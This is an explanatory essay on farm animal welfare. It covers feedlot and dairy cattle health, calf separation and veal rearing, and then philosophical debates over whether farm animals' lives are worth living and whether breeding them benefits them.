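A feedlot is outdoors but has few of the advantages of a field. Rain can turn the ground to mud, which makes it hard for cattle to walk and rest. Mud also softens their hooves, so they are easily injured or infected. In hot, dry weather, dust can damage their lungs. The risk of heat stress increases above about 24 to 26°C, and the experts recommend enough shade for all the animals at once. Cattle at pasture have other problems, including parasites, predators, poor grass and cold, wet winters.

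Farmers also castrate many male calves and destroy calves' horn buds. EFSA's experts would avoid both where possible, for instance by breeding cattle that never grow horns. When either procedure is done, they want calves of any age to get a local anaesthetic and a longer-acting painkiller, though they doubt that any combination of drugs removes all the pain. The available data do not clearly support the common belief that castration hurts younger calves less, although their smaller wounds heal faster.

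In a few beef breeds, the animal's own body is a major source of harm. Most Belgian Blue cattle have two copies of a mutation that gives them enormous muscles. Their calves are often too large for the mother's pelvis, so about 90 per cent of births are by caesarean section. The experts recommend that farmers stop breeding from animals with two copies.

EU law has specific welfare rules for laying hens, broilers, pigs and calves, but beef cattle have only the general protection of a 1998 directive. According to Økologisk Nu, the new rules that the Commission promised with target dates in July 2026 are for hens, broilers and pigs.

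### How grain damages the rumen and liver

Cattle digest grass in the rumen, a large chamber where microbes ferment plant material and release acids that the animal absorbs and uses for energy. Grass needs a lot of chewing, and chewing produces saliva containing bicarbonate, which neutralises some of the acid. Grain contains much more starch, which ferments quickly, and it needs less chewing. A steer that eats mostly grain therefore produces acid faster and has less saliva to neutralise it.

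Intensive farms feed cattle grain and other concentrates to make them grow faster. Concentrates make up 55 to 90 per cent of a typical mixed ration. If acid builds up faster than the rumen can absorb it, the rumen's pH falls. When the pH stays at about 5.0 to 5.5, the animal has subacute rumen acidosis, the most common digestive disorder in beef cattle. The rumen wall can become inflamed and let bacteria in. Dying rumen bacteria also release toxins that can disturb the blood supply to the hooves and cause lameness.

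The usual explanation is that bacteria get through the damaged wall and can travel in the blood to the liver, where they form abscesses (pockets of pus). However, *Quantification of major bacterial pathogens in liver abscesses* notes signs that some of the bacteria come from further down the gut. *Retrospective analysis of illness and liver abscesses in low-risk, crossbred beef cattle* reports that between 10 and 50 per cent of cattle in a group have liver abscesses. *Longitudinal assessment of the prevalence of Fusobacterium necrophorum* gives a wider range for single pens, from none to 95.5 per cent.

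Many affected cattle show no outward signs, according to *Effects of corn silage inclusion in the finishing diet on performance*, so it is hard to know how much the abscesses hurt. The abscesses slow growth and reduce carcass value, which gives farmers a financial reason to prevent them. More hay or other roughage would help, but the most common method is to feed antibiotics continuously. *Interactions between time on diet, antibiotic treatment, and liver abscess development* reports that one of these drugs, tylosin, cuts the number of cattle with abscesses by more than half. Like the antibiotics Harrison criticised, tylosin lets farmers keep using a diet that would otherwise make more animals ill.

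EFSA's experts recommend less grain, more fibre and a gradual change of diet over the first four weeks of fattening. They could not say how much fibre is enough, because too few studies have compared different amounts.

### Why dairy cows last about three lactations

A dairy cow has to calve to give milk, so farmers try to get her pregnant again within a few months of each birth. *The relationship between lameness prevalence and pasture access in 659 dairy herds* (Tillack, Merle and colleagues, 2024) uses a 397-day cycle for German cows, with about 350 days of milking and 47 days of rest before the next calf. The cow is both pregnant and producing milk for much of the cycle.

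Dairy cows produce far more milk than their ancestors did. The average American cow's annual yield rose by about 130 kilograms a year from 1961 to 2018, more than 7 tonnes in total (Dallago, Wade and colleagues, 2021, *Keeping Dairy Cows for Longer*). In the first weeks after calving, a high-yielding cow puts more energy into milk than she gets from her feed, so she draws on her body's reserves. This makes her more vulnerable to metabolic illness and to mastitis, a painful udder inflammation usually caused by infection.

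One health problem often leads to another. A lame cow eats less, which worsens her shortage of energy. She also shows fewer signs of being in heat, so the farmer may miss the right time to inseminate her. If she does not become pregnant, her milk dwindles and there is no new calf to restart it.

The reasons farmers give for culling fit this pattern. *Longevity and Culling Reasons in Dairy Herds in Southern Brazil* (De Almeida, de Paula and colleagues, 2025) followed 26 herds in confined housing from 2007 to 2016. Farmers culled about 24 per cent of their cows each year, and another 3.8 per cent died. Infertility accounted for 34 per cent of culls, udder problems for 20 per cent, and foot and leg problems for 18 per cent.

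The researchers classed 89.5 per cent of these culls as "involuntary", meaning that the farmer culled the cow for a reason other than low milk yield. The term is misleading for infertility. An infertile cow may be healthy enough to live for years, but the farmer chooses to cull her because she will soon cost more to feed than her milk is worth.

In the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, dairy cows last an average of 3.1 to 3.3 years after their first calving, or about three lactations. High yields are probably part of the reason. New Zealand's cows, which live mostly at pasture, give less than half as much milk as Canada's and last about 2.5 times as long after first calving. But yields rose greatly in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands without any clear change in how long cows lasted. Within a herd, farmers are also less likely to cull the cows that give the most milk.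 Dallago and colleagues estimated these lifespans from the share of cows slaughtered each year, a method that overstates how long cows last in countries where herds are growing.

### How much dairy farms differ

Lameness is one of the most widely measured welfare problems in dairy cows. Tillack and colleagues used data from vets who visited 659 German farms with loose housing, where cows can walk around, between 2016 and 2019. On the median farm, 29.4 per cent of cows were lame and 8.2 per cent were severely lame. Lameness was below 18.7 per cent on a quarter of farms and above 42 per cent on another quarter.

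Older surveys found even larger gaps. Grandin (2010), in *The Importance of Measurement to Improve the Welfare of Livestock*, cites a 2006 study of cubicle barns, where cows can walk about and lie down in individual stalls. On average, 24.6 per cent of the cows were lame, compared with 5.4 per cent in the best tenth of herds. In a survey of 53 British dairies published in 2005, up to 6 per cent of cows were lame on the best fifth of farms and 33 to 62 per cent on the worst fifth. Grandin suggests that many farmers do not notice lameness slowly increasing because they see only their own cows and never count the lame ones.

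Comparisons between countries are less reliable. *An Investigation of Dairy Cattle Welfare in Commercial Iranian Farms* (2025) found that a median of 33 per cent of cows were lame and 3.1 per cent were severely lame, less than half the worldwide median for severe lameness. *Prevalence and risk factors for lameness in dairy cattle on selected farms* found that 5.8 per cent of cattle were lame on 37 small farms in Ethiopia, where cows give far less milk. But that sample included animals as young as one year old, and 12.3 per cent of the cattle over six were lame.

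Housing explains only part of the variation. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare of dairy cows*, another EFSA opinion, found that no type of housing was consistently best for lameness, mastitis or metabolic disease. Housing types differed more clearly in freedom of movement. Cows have the least in tie-stalls, where farmers tether them in place, more in cubicle barns, more again in barns with an open bedded area, and the most at pasture. The experts recommend ending permanent tethering and providing at least 9 square metres of indoor space and one cubicle per cow, with soft, dry bedding.

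Changes that help one part of a cow's body can also harm another. Straw yards tend to be better for cows' legs than cubicles, but studies find mastitis more often in straw yards, and the yards need a lot of clean straw. Roomier cubicles make it easier for cows to lie down and get up, but cows may get dirtier in them, which is bad for their udders.

Pasture seems to help with lameness. On the German farms, the share of lame cows was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for each extra hour a day at pasture, within a range of 2 to 10 hours a day averaged over the year. Nearly half the farms gave their cows no pasture at all. Soft ground is a plausible reason for the difference, but farmers who graze their cows may also look after them differently. The vets also scored a few herds while they were on pasture, where cows tend to walk better, so the benefit may be exaggerated.

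The evidence on pasture and mastitis is mixed. In one German study, 21 per cent of cows on farms without grazing had high cell counts in their milk, a sign of udder infection, and 15.5 per cent did on farms with grazing. In another, 20 per cent of cows had high counts in winter on the farms that grazed them longest, compared with 10 per cent on farms with little or no grazing.

EFSA's experts also proposed five simple warning signs to help inspectors find bad farms: more cows than cubicles, less than 7 square metres per cow, cubicles of the wrong size, more than 8 per cent of cows dying on the farm each year, and less than two months a year with access to pasture. Any one of these would be a reason to examine the cows, though nobody had yet tested the scheme in practice. Published research did not show that other records, such as milk yield or herd size, were reliable guides.

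### Separating cow and calf

In *A survey on management of milk feeding, weaning and housing* (2025), 85 per cent of European respondents reported that conventional dairy farms usually separate calves from their mothers within 12 hours of birth. Organic farms often wait longer, sometimes up to a week. Many calves then live alone for their first weeks.

*Changing the frame* (2026) lists the reasons farmers and vets give for separating calves from their mothers early. They want to make sure the calf gets enough colostrum, the antibody-rich first milk, and to protect it from disease. They may lack space to keep the pair together, and they believe early separation is less distressing than later separation. Calves that suckle also drink milk the farmer could sell. The paper notes that there is little evidence that early separation makes calves healthier.

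The argument about distress has more support. In *Welfare of calves*, Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) found that a calf shows little or no distress if the farmer removes it shortly after birth. Distress is worst if the calf is removed after the bond has formed, at about four days, and before six to ten weeks. But the benefits of contact also grow with time. Calves are more vigorous after a few hours with their mothers, gain more weight after four days, have less diarrhoea after two weeks and develop better social skills after twelve weeks.

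A calf separated from its mother at birth loses these benefits even if it does not miss her. Calves without their mothers also suck one another or repeatedly lick objects more often. As a first step, Nielsen and colleagues recommend keeping the cow and calf together for at least 24 hours, then housing the calf with another calf. In the longer term, they want calves to stay with their mothers until weaning. They had little data on how separation affects the cow.

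Farms that keep cows and calves together seem to have better calf welfare. Rademann, Schneider and Waiblinger (2025), in *Welfare of calves and heifers on dairy farms with cow-calf contact rearing*, compared 25 Austrian farms that kept them together, mostly for at least 12 weeks, with 25 that separated them within a day. On a standard welfare assessment, 20 per cent of the contact farms were rated "excellent" for calves, compared with none of the others. But the contact farms also gave their calves more space and pasture and removed fewer horn buds, so contact may explain only part of the difference.

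A small experiment in Iran had less encouraging results for health. Panahi, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Partial Cow–Calf Contact and Social Companions*, assigned 30 newborn calves to different forms of care during winter. Fourteen spent five hours a day with their mothers and the rest of the time with another calf. At 80 days they weighed 92.8 kilograms, compared with 83.8 for calves that had a companion but no mother. But they tended to show more signs of illness, and two died of pneumonia, while one of the sixteen calves without their mothers died.

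With so few calves, the deaths could easily be due to chance. The calves also had to walk through an open passage to reach their mothers in a windier barn, so the cold may have harmed them rather than the contact. Calves kept alone were less healthy than those kept in pairs without their mothers, which supports EFSA's advice to give every calf a companion.

### Calves raised for veal and beef

Dairy farms produce more calves than they need to replace their cows. Farmers raise many of the surplus calves, most of them male, for veal or beef. Producers of white veal still keep calves short of iron, because paler meat sells for more.

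EU law has ended the worst of what Harrison described. Calves must live in groups after eight weeks of age, and their blood must contain at least 4.5 millimoles per litre of haemoglobin, the iron-rich protein that carries oxygen. Below that level, calves grow poorly and have more diarrhoea and lung disease. EFSA's experts recommend raising the minimum to 5.3, because calves at that level still had to breathe harder during exercise than calves with more iron. The experts had little evidence on levels between 4.5 and 5.3.

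Veal calves may also have too little fibre to chew. The experts estimated that a calf needs about 1 kilogram of fibre a day, averaged over its first six months, to ruminate as much as it would if it could eat freely. On 0.19 kilograms a day, it would ruminate for 5.5 fewer hours daily. Calves deprived of chewing often roll their tongues repeatedly, much as crated sows bite bars.

The legal minimum space for a calf in a group is about 1.8 square metres. The experts estimated that each calf needs 20 square metres to run and play as much as it wants. They suggested 3 square metres as a less satisfactory minimum, which leaves room to lie stretched out and play a little. They also recommended putting calves in groups of two to seven within their first week, since small groups give them company without greatly increasing the risk of lung disease.

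Other dairy calves are raised for beef, and farmers in the United States increasingly cross dairy cows with beef bulls for this purpose. These calves can enter a feedlot much younger than calves from beef herds. They may therefore spend longer on slatted floors, where lameness gets worse with time, and they miss the months at pasture that improve the lives of many beef cattle.

### From cattle to livestock in general

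How much cattle matter to the overall picture depends on whether livestock are measured by number or by weight. Cattle are only about 0.4 per cent of the land animals slaughtered each year and about 5 per cent of those alive at any moment, but they make up more than half the weight of all livestock. If all cattle lived well and all other livestock lived badly, most livestock would be thriving by weight but very few by number.

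Weight is a poor unit for welfare, because a steer that doubles in weight does not have twice as many experiences. The number of animals alive is a better guide to lasting harms. By that measure, cattle are only about one in twenty farmed land animals, so even if they all had excellent lives, the rest would be unaffected. Some comparisons of farmed species rate beef cattle's welfare highest, but we can infer little about broilers from that, or about a cow on a hillside from evidence gathered in broiler sheds.

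Generalising from the cattle that researchers have studied to all 1.5 billion is also risky. American feedlots hold only about 1 per cent of the world's cattle at any time. Most cattle live outside Europe and North America, many of them on small farms or open grazing land, where they may have more freedom but less food, shade or veterinary care. Far fewer researchers have measured how those animals fare.

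## Whether these lives are worth living

Lameness and bitten tails make an animal's life worse, but its life may still contain enough good to be worth living.

Having a life worth living is a low standard. A steer whose pleasures barely exceed its pains meets it, but few people would call its life good. A life can also be better than an alternative without being worth living. A hen moved from a cage to a barn may be better off but still have a bad life, and a farmed pig may fare better than a starving wild boar even if neither has a life worth living.

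### The Farm Animal Welfare Council's scheme

In October 2009 the Farm Animal Welfare Council (FAWC), an independent body that advised the British government, proposed that every farm animal should have a life worth living. Earlier policy had focused on preventing cruelty and unnecessary suffering. *A life worth living?* (2010), a review from the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, describes FAWC's three levels of quality of life.

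- An animal with a life not worth living is "literally better off dead". Its keeper should quickly improve its life or kill it humanely.
- A life worth living would be the legal minimum. The animal's good experiences must outweigh its bad ones, and any suffering must be necessary, proportionate and minimal. Its keeper must also meet its needs and some of its wants, meaning things it could do without but that improve its life.
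- A good life is well above the legal minimum, with opportunities for comfort, pleasure and interest.

FAWC illustrated the lowest level with a broiler that goes lame between its second and fourth week, gets steadily worse and dies because it cannot reach food or water. Such a bird would spend about half its life in severe, unrelenting pain. Few people would dispute that its life is not worth living, but that judgement depends on the severity of the pain as well as its duration. A bird with three happy weeks and three weeks of mild aches might still have a life worth living. The example is also not typical, because most broilers do not die this way. In the trial by Rayner and colleagues, 6.2 per cent of the fast-growing birds died or were culled on the farm, from all causes.

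ALAW's *The Farm Animal Welfare Council (FAWC)* (2023), a summary for animal welfare lawyers, lists several warning signs that FAWC suggested for whole farming systems, including severe distress, frustrated natural behaviour, physical debilitation and a lack of any positive experience. FAWC also found it hard to see how hens in bare battery cages, or beef cattle kept for long periods on slats without pasture, could ever have a good life. This criticism is weaker than it may sound, because an animal can have a life worth living without having a good one.

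### What the threshold allows

FAWC defined the central idea rather loosely. Yeates (2011), in *Is ‘a life worth living’ a concept worth having?*, tried to make it precise by setting the zero point at having no experiences, as under a general anaesthetic or after death. A life is worth living if it contains more good than bad, and worth avoiding if it contains more bad than good. A life in which the two balance exactly has zero value to the animal, as does the life of an animal that cannot feel anything.

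This gives the concept an advantage over words such as "humane" or "acceptable", which have no fixed meaning. Yeates argues that if a breed of broiler would have a life worth avoiding in either of two housing systems, the farmer should find a system that gives every bird a life worth living, or stop keeping the breed, rather than choose the less harmful of the two systems.

But a rule that every animal must clear the threshold can have odd results, because it protects the worst-off animal even when that makes the others worse off. Farmers dock lambs' tails to prevent fly-strike, in which maggots feed on a living sheep. Docking hurts for hours or days, while fly-strike lasts about ten days and can be bad enough to make a lamb's whole life worth avoiding. If fly-strike is rare, docking the entire flock may cause more pain than it prevents, yet the rule still favours docking. It could also favour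 a cage in which every hen's life is barely worth living over a free-range farm where most hens do far better but a few have lives not worth living.

The threshold also permits some treatment that most people would condemn. A farmer could give a bull years of pleasant grazing and then sell it for a cruel fight, and its life might still be good on balance. FAWC's condition that suffering be necessary and minimal would rule this out, but Yeates points out that the condition is a moral principle separate from whether a life is good on balance.

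Animals that feel nothing are another hard case. FAWC opposed using biotechnology to produce pigs that cannot feel pain and do not respond to other pigs. On Yeates's account, such a pig would be better off than one with a life worth avoiding but worse off than one with a life worth living. Someone who objects to creating it must care about something besides the balance of its good and bad experiences.

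### Norwood and Lusk's scores

The simplest way to judge whether a farm animal's life is worth living is to ask someone who knows the farms. The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood scored each kind of US farm animal from −10 to 10 in *Compassion, by the Pound*, a 2011 book written with Jayson Lusk. A negative score meant the animal was better off dead. Knutsson (2013) published an email exchange in which Norwood explained the scores.

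Browning's *Assessing Measures of Animal Welfare* compares Norwood's scores for production animals with those of others who tried the same exercise. The table shows three of them, along with Norwood's separate scores for breeding animals.

| Animal | Norwood: breeding animal | Norwood: production animal | Warren | Shields | Norowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Dairy cows | – | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
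| Broilers | −4 | 3 | −6 | −8 | −13 |
| Cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | −7 | – | −7 |
| Pigs | −7 | −2 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Veal calves | – | −8 | −7 | – | – |
| Caged hens | 3 | −8 | −8 | −7 | −25 |

Norowitz's scale goes down to −25, so only the signs of those scores can be compared with the rest. All four scorers put pigs and caged hens below zero and beef cattle above it. They disagree about broilers, which matters most because broilers are so numerous. In another set of scores, Savoie and colleagues put even beef cattle below zero.

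Norwood's scores imply that chicken farming adds to the total welfare of chickens, even though he thinks broiler breeders are better off dead. He scores broilers at 3 and breeders at −4. There is about one breeder for every 144 broilers, so the simple sum is 144 × 3 − 4 = 428.

That sum doesn't account for breeders living longer than broilers. Norwood told Knutsson that he scored the emotions an animal feels throughout its life, so each score works like an average and needs to be multiplied by the animal's lifespan. A breeder that lives 60 weeks lives ten times as long as a six-week broiler, so its −4 counts as −40 and the total falls to 432 − 40 = 392.

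The total depends almost entirely on how broilers fare. The breeders' hunger is terrible for them but barely affects it. The total would turn negative only if the broiler score fell from 3 to below 40/144, or about 0.28. Even if breeders had the worst possible score of −10, the broiler score would have to fall below 0.7. With Warren's score of −6 for broilers, the total would be −904.

Sows matter more to the total for pork because each has fewer offspring. Suppose a sow lives three years and 50 of her piglets are slaughtered at six months. Counting six months as one unit of time, the sow contributes 6 × −7 = −42 and the piglets 50 × −2 = −100. Norwood scores sows on crate-free farms at −5, which improves the total only from −142 to −130 because the fattening pigs still live in the same pens. He scores both sows and fattening pigs at +4 when they have shelter and pasture, which would raise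 the total to +224 with the same number of piglets.

### Whether the scores are too high

In *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, a review of a draft of the book, Tomasik (2009) called Norwood's assessments "far too optimistic". He doubted that broilers enjoy their lives on average, and said he would not want even a mildly pleasant life of 45 days if it ended in slaughter. He assumed that Norwood had included the pain of slaughter, but Norwood later told Knutsson that this pain probably made little or no difference to the scores because it is over quickly.

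Including slaughter would change little on Norwood's scale. Forty-two days at +3 total 126 points, and if the last day scored −10, the lowest possible score, the total would still be 113. So Tomasik's point holds only if dying can be many times worse than a score of −10. It might be when stunning fails and the bird is conscious as its throat is cut. Browning notes that the worst suffering may be more intense than the greatest pleasure, which a scale from −10 to 10 cannot represent.

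Tomasik's doubt about the birds' daily lives is the more serious challenge. Norwood called his scores "little more than judgment calls". He told Knutsson that the killing of male chicks would count against eggs even if the chicks felt no pain, so at least one score reflects something other than the animals' feelings. This supports Browning's objection that intuitive scores may measure which farms the observer likes rather than how the animals feel. Browning also cites research in which experts' ratings of pigs and cattle depended strongly on their professional affiliation.

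Browning prefers measures taken from the animals themselves. In one test, researchers teach an animal that a light on one side of a room means food and a light on the other side means a loud noise. They then switch on a light in the middle. Animals that have had mostly good experiences tend to respond as if food were coming, and animals that have had mostly bad ones tend to respond as if the noise were coming. The training may cheer up a bored animal, which could distort the result. The test also has no obvious zero point, so it can show that one hen is more optimistic than another without showing whether either has a life worth living.

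### Adding up pain and pleasure

Another approach is to add up an animal's pain and pleasure over time, weighted by intensity. The Welfare Footprint Institute's figures imply that a conventional broiler spends about half its waking life in significant pain, with roughly 330 hours of hurtful pain, 50 of disabling pain, and about 375 waking hours without either.

If an hour of disabling pain is as bad as five hours of hurtful pain, the bird's total pain is equivalent to 580 hours of hurtful pain. For pleasure to balance this pain, the bird's other waking hours would have to be, on average, about one and a half times as good as hurtful pain is bad. If disabling pain is twenty times as bad as hurtful pain, they would have to be three and a half times as good. Some painful hours may also contain pleasure, which would lower the required averages. But broilers spend much of their time sitting on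 litter, and an ordinary hour of that seems unlikely to be so enjoyable.

The weights are guesses, and nobody has measured broilers' pleasure in the same way as their pain. *Fair or fowl?* (2023), a report on British farm animals, argues that pain has so many possible causes that estimating how long each lasts is not yet feasible on a large scale. *Extending ideas about animal welfare assessment to include 'quality of life'* also finds unresolved difficulties in judging whole lives and concludes that farmers will still need ordinary welfare codes.

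Some researchers combine quality and length of life without deciding at what point a life becomes worth living. Browning describes a later index by Scherer and colleagues that multiplies the number of animals by the length of their lives and a suffering score from 0 to 1. The best possible life scores 0, so the index never gives pleasure a positive value. A contented steer with a score of 0.2 would add to the total harm with every extra year it lived. An index like this can help compare farms, but it cannot show that any animal's life is worth living.

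### Asking a vet

One could ask vets whether they would recommend euthanasia for a pet that lived as a broiler or a sow does. Vets regularly decide when a pet would be better off dead, so they have practical experience that most philosophers and economists lack.

A vet deciding whether to euthanize an animal considers only its remaining life. If a pig had five pleasant months and then an incurable illness, euthanasia would be right even if the pig's whole life had been well worth living. A calf that had suffered terribly and then recovered should live, although its life so far might have been bad on balance. To judge a whole life, vets would have to consider each stage separately and then decide how much each counts.

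Vets and owners can also reach radically different conclusions about the same animal, because, as *Quality of life* notes, they have to infer its feelings. *The value of animal life* (Sandøe and Christiansen, 2007) adds that the decision to euthanize depends partly on how much someone values an animal's life in itself. Many people keep a pet alive through slightly bad months out of affection. If vets recommended euthanasia for most caged hens, that would be strong evidence that the hens' lives were bad, but their refusal to recommend it would be only weak evidence that the lives were good.

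### Choosing to be born as a farm animal

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2022) uses what he calls a reincarnation test in *Food and Farming*. He imagines a choice after death between coming back once as a particular kind of animal and not coming back at all. He would rather not come back than be an intensively farmed pig or chicken. He suspects the same may be true of many intensively farmed, grain-fed cattle, and is unsure about dairy cows. But he would choose to come back as an animal on a good humane farm.

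It is unclear what the choice involves, since a person with a pig's mind would hardly be the same person. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the test is vague, but says he gets the same answer however he fills in the details and has not yet met anyone with a definite reaction the other way.

A more serious problem is that people may reject an animal's life for human reasons. Someone who loves books and conversation might refuse to be even a happy chicken. Godfrey-Smith's willingness to live on a humane farm suggests that this is not his reason. But his answer still depends on what he already believes about how pigs and chickens feel. The test can show people what their beliefs imply, but it provides no new evidence about the animals.

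### Ashbach's defence of factory farming

In *A Limited Defense of Factory Farming*, the political scientist Ashbach provisionally concludes that animals on American factory farms typically have lives worth living. He argues that critics list the harms of farming but leave out the benefits to the animals, such as food, company and life itself. He compares their lives with not existing, because farmers would not have bred most of them for any other purpose.

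Ashbach is right that any fair estimate must include the animals' pleasures, that living among droppings may disgust a human more than it bothers a pig, and that a brief procedure can sound worse when described than it is. He also supports some reforms. He thinks the treatment of broilers, caged hens and veal calves is probably worse than the savings justify, and he advises shoppers to favour pork or beef over chicken.

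His evidence that the animals' lives are good on balance is much weaker. He suggests that an animal that resists death must find its life worth living, but admits that this resistance may be instinctive. He also considers a choice much like Godfrey-Smith's, but acknowledges that humans cannot know what a chicken's life is like. He therefore relies heavily on how animals behave, including in videos of beak trimming, castration and ear notching, where they seem to him less distressed than written accounts suggest.

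A video of a procedure may miss most of the pain. In the New Zealand research on removing horn buds, calves given only a local anaesthetic showed signs of stress hours later. Even daily pain can be hard to see. A lame broiler may sit quietly, but lame birds prefer feed that contains a painkiller. A short clip of a procedure also doesn't show the longest-lasting harms, such as a breeder hen's hunger or a sow's confinement.

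Ashbach writes that even sows in gestation crates give little sign that life brings them no net benefit, "stereotypic behavior notwithstanding". But anyone who judges sows' lives by their behaviour should take into account stereotypic behaviour such as repetitive bar-biting. It is evidence against Ashbach's view, though not proof that a sow's life is worth avoiding, and he gives no reason to set it aside.

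Part of the disagreement is about values and cannot be settled by evidence about pigs or chickens. Ashbach treats being alive and conscious as a great good in itself, in addition to any pleasure it brings. If that is right, an animal could have more pain than pleasure and still be better off alive, so a life would much more easily count as worth living. Yeates counts having no experiences as zero, so consciousness has no value apart from how it feels.

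Ashbach also thinks that even if the animals' lives are bad on balance, factory farming is acceptable when it benefits humans more than it harms animals, perhaps with animals' pain counting for less. This might justify factory farming, but it would not mean that the animals were thriving.

On this evidence, beef cattle that spend months at pasture with their mothers probably have lives worth living, while broiler breeders, caged hens and sows kept in crates probably do not. Fast-growing broilers are harder to judge, but Norwood's +3 seems too high given their lameness, inactivity and high death rates. The RSPCA, a British animal charity, concluded from a trial of broiler breeds that conventional breeding fails to give many of these birds a life worth living. That conclusion is reasonable but goes further than the data, because the trial measured health and behaviour, not whether the good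 in a bird's whole life outweighs the bad.

### Whether an early death is a loss

A life can be worth living and still end too soon. An animal can meet Yeates's threshold without living out its natural lifespan, and Norwood's scores don't include the years lost to slaughter. If a pig spent six months on pasture with a score of +4 and could have lived ten more years at that score, slaughter would deprive it of twenty times as much good as it had had.

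Some people deny that a painless death harms an animal. FAWC set out both sides in a report on education about farm animal welfare. Many people find it obvious that a healthy animal with a good life loses something when it is killed early. Others think it loses very little if the killing is humane, because farm animals are far less able than humans to imagine the future.

An animal that makes no plans avoids one harm of death, because it has no projects to interrupt, but it still loses whatever pleasures it would have had. A human baby cannot imagine its future either, yet most people think a baby who dies loses a great deal. A baby may lose more than a pig because it would have grown into a person with plans, but the pig still loses something.

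Godfrey-Smith is more comfortable with killing animals on good farms. He points out that every animal must die somehow, and that a wild animal may die of hunger, disease or cold. He also thinks a farmer should be judged on the whole life they give an animal, including its end. This is a good reason not to consider slaughter in isolation. But a pig may still lose something by being killed at six months, even though it would die eventually, just as killing a healthy person of thirty harms them even though everyone dies.

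If, as Ashbach argues, a pig's struggle against death shows that its life is good, the struggle also suggests that slaughter takes something good away from it. He could still say that a short good life is better for the pig than none, but not that the killing does it no harm.

How much an animal loses by being slaughtered early depends on the life it would otherwise have had. Yeates imagines a broiler whose breeding would make it suffer if it lived beyond 60 days. If a farmer kills it after 32 generally pleasant days, it loses at most 28 good ones. A broiler breeder that would have stayed hungry may lose nothing by dying. A healthy animal loses the most when its keeper treats it well and could go on doing so.

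## Whether being brought into existence benefits farm animals

A pig slaughtered at six months loses years of life, but it would never have lived if nobody ate pork. Some defenders of meat conclude that people who eat animals do them a favour. Henry Salt, an English campaigner for vegetarianism, mockingly called this argument the "logic of the larder".

1. Farm animals exist only because people eat them.
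2. Their lives are good for them, with more good in them than bad.
3. Causing a good life to exist benefits the one who lives it.
4. So the practice of eating animals benefits the animals.

The claim that farm animals exist only because people eat them is largely true, and the argument easily extends to hens and dairy cows, which exist for their eggs and milk. The claim also roughly holds for a single shopper, as the philosopher Abelard Podgorski explains in *The Diner's Defence*. Farmers don't notice one unsold chicken, but if every ten-thousandth sale prompts them to raise 10,000 more, each purchase has a one in 10,000 chance of adding 10,000 birds, or one bird on average. Extra demand also raises prices, which leads other people to buy less, so production rises by less than the amount bought. Podgorski cites an estimate by Norwood and Lusk that each extra pound of meat someone eats raises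 production by 0.68 to 0.76 pounds.

The logic of the larder depends on the animals having good lives, which is probably true of many beef cattle but probably false of caged hens, crated sows and broiler breeders. If creating a good life benefits an animal, creating a bad one harms it, so anyone who accepts this logic and thinks broilers have bad lives should conclude that buying chicken harms chickens.

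The remaining questions are whether existence can benefit an animal at all and, if it can, what the animal's keeper is then allowed to do to it.

### Stephen, Ritchie and Salt

Salt published a book on animals' rights in 1892. The philosopher D. G. Ritchie replied in *Natural Rights* in 1895, asking, "if all the world were Vegetarians, would there be any sheep or cattle?" A year later the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that concern for animals was the weakest argument for vegetarianism, and that the pig "has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon."

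In *The Philosopher and the Pig*, Salt (1896) answered both men by imagining the pig's reply. The pig points out that nobody consulted it before it was born, and that it did not "purchase life on condition of [its] own butchery". It suspects that the philosopher decided to eat pork first and looked for a moral reason afterwards.

Salt set out his objections more fully in *The Sanctity of Life* (1898), a reply to the surgeon Sir Henry Thompson, who had praised meat-eaters for giving life to millions of animals. Salt thought the same reasoning would excuse slave-breeders and parents who mistreated their children. Fox-hunters already used it when they said that foxes would have died out without them, and a member of parliament had argued in 1883 that a pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all.

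Salt also thought the argument's comparison between existing and never existing was meaningless. An existing pig can be happy or unhappy, he argued, but nothing is true of a pig that never exists. No pig is waiting to be born, so nobody can make a bargain with it. He made the point again in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), this time against the clergyman Dean Inge, and quoted the Roman poet Lucretius, who asked what harm it would have done us never to have been born.

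Salt was right that the pig owes nothing, because it never agreed to a bargain. But his point about non-existence would also excuse a farmer who bred an animal to live in agony from birth to death. The farmer could say that the animal was no worse off, because it had no earlier or alternative state to compare its life with. Most people would think the farmer had done something terrible to that animal.

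### How existence can be good without being better

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2008) offers a solution to this difficulty in *Eating animals the nice way*. "Better" and "worse" compare two conditions of the same individual, and an animal that never exists has no condition. "Good" and "bad" need no such comparison, so a life can be bad for an animal if spent in agony or good for it if contented, even though neither life is better or worse for the animal than never existing. Podgorski agrees and points out that anyone who denies that existence can benefit an animal must also deny that it can harm one.

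Existing can be good for a contented steer, but if its keeper had never bred it, no steer would have been worse off. As McMahan puts it, no individual has an interest in being caused to exist. People therefore cannot defend eating meat by appealing to the interests of animals that would otherwise never be born.

There may still be a reason to create good lives because they make the world better, even though nobody would miss out if those lives were never created. McMahan doubts that this reason is strong, since few people think a couple has a moral duty to have a child just because the child would be happy. But most people think it would be wrong to have a child who would be utterly miserable. McMahan admits that nobody has satisfactorily explained why happiness and misery should count so differently. If they do count differently, the good lives cattle would have at pasture are little reason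 to breed them, while the bad lives hens would have in cages are a strong reason not to breed them.

### Zangwill's duty to eat meat

The philosopher Nick Zangwill defends a bold version of the logic of the larder in *Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat* (2021). He argues that people have a duty to eat meat where doing so continues a long practice that has benefited animals of that kind. He bases this duty on past benefits, like a duty to look after elderly parents, so it does not require farmers to breed as many animals as they can.

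Zangwill applies the argument only to "animals that overall have a good life". He accepts that factory-farmed animals may have little or no quality of life, in which case his argument doesn't cover them. He suggests that at least 5 per cent of meat production meets this condition, and his favourite example is New Zealand's grazing sheep. Sheep and cattle are much bigger than chickens, so if most of that meat is lamb and beef, it comes from far fewer than 5 per cent of the animals slaughtered.

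Zangwill answers the complaint that killing wrongs the animal by imagining a farm animal that can reason and speak for an hour and uses the time to protest. He would call it a selfish free rider because it owes its life to a practice that depends on animals dying young. In his view, it should accept its fate, much as people should pay their taxes.

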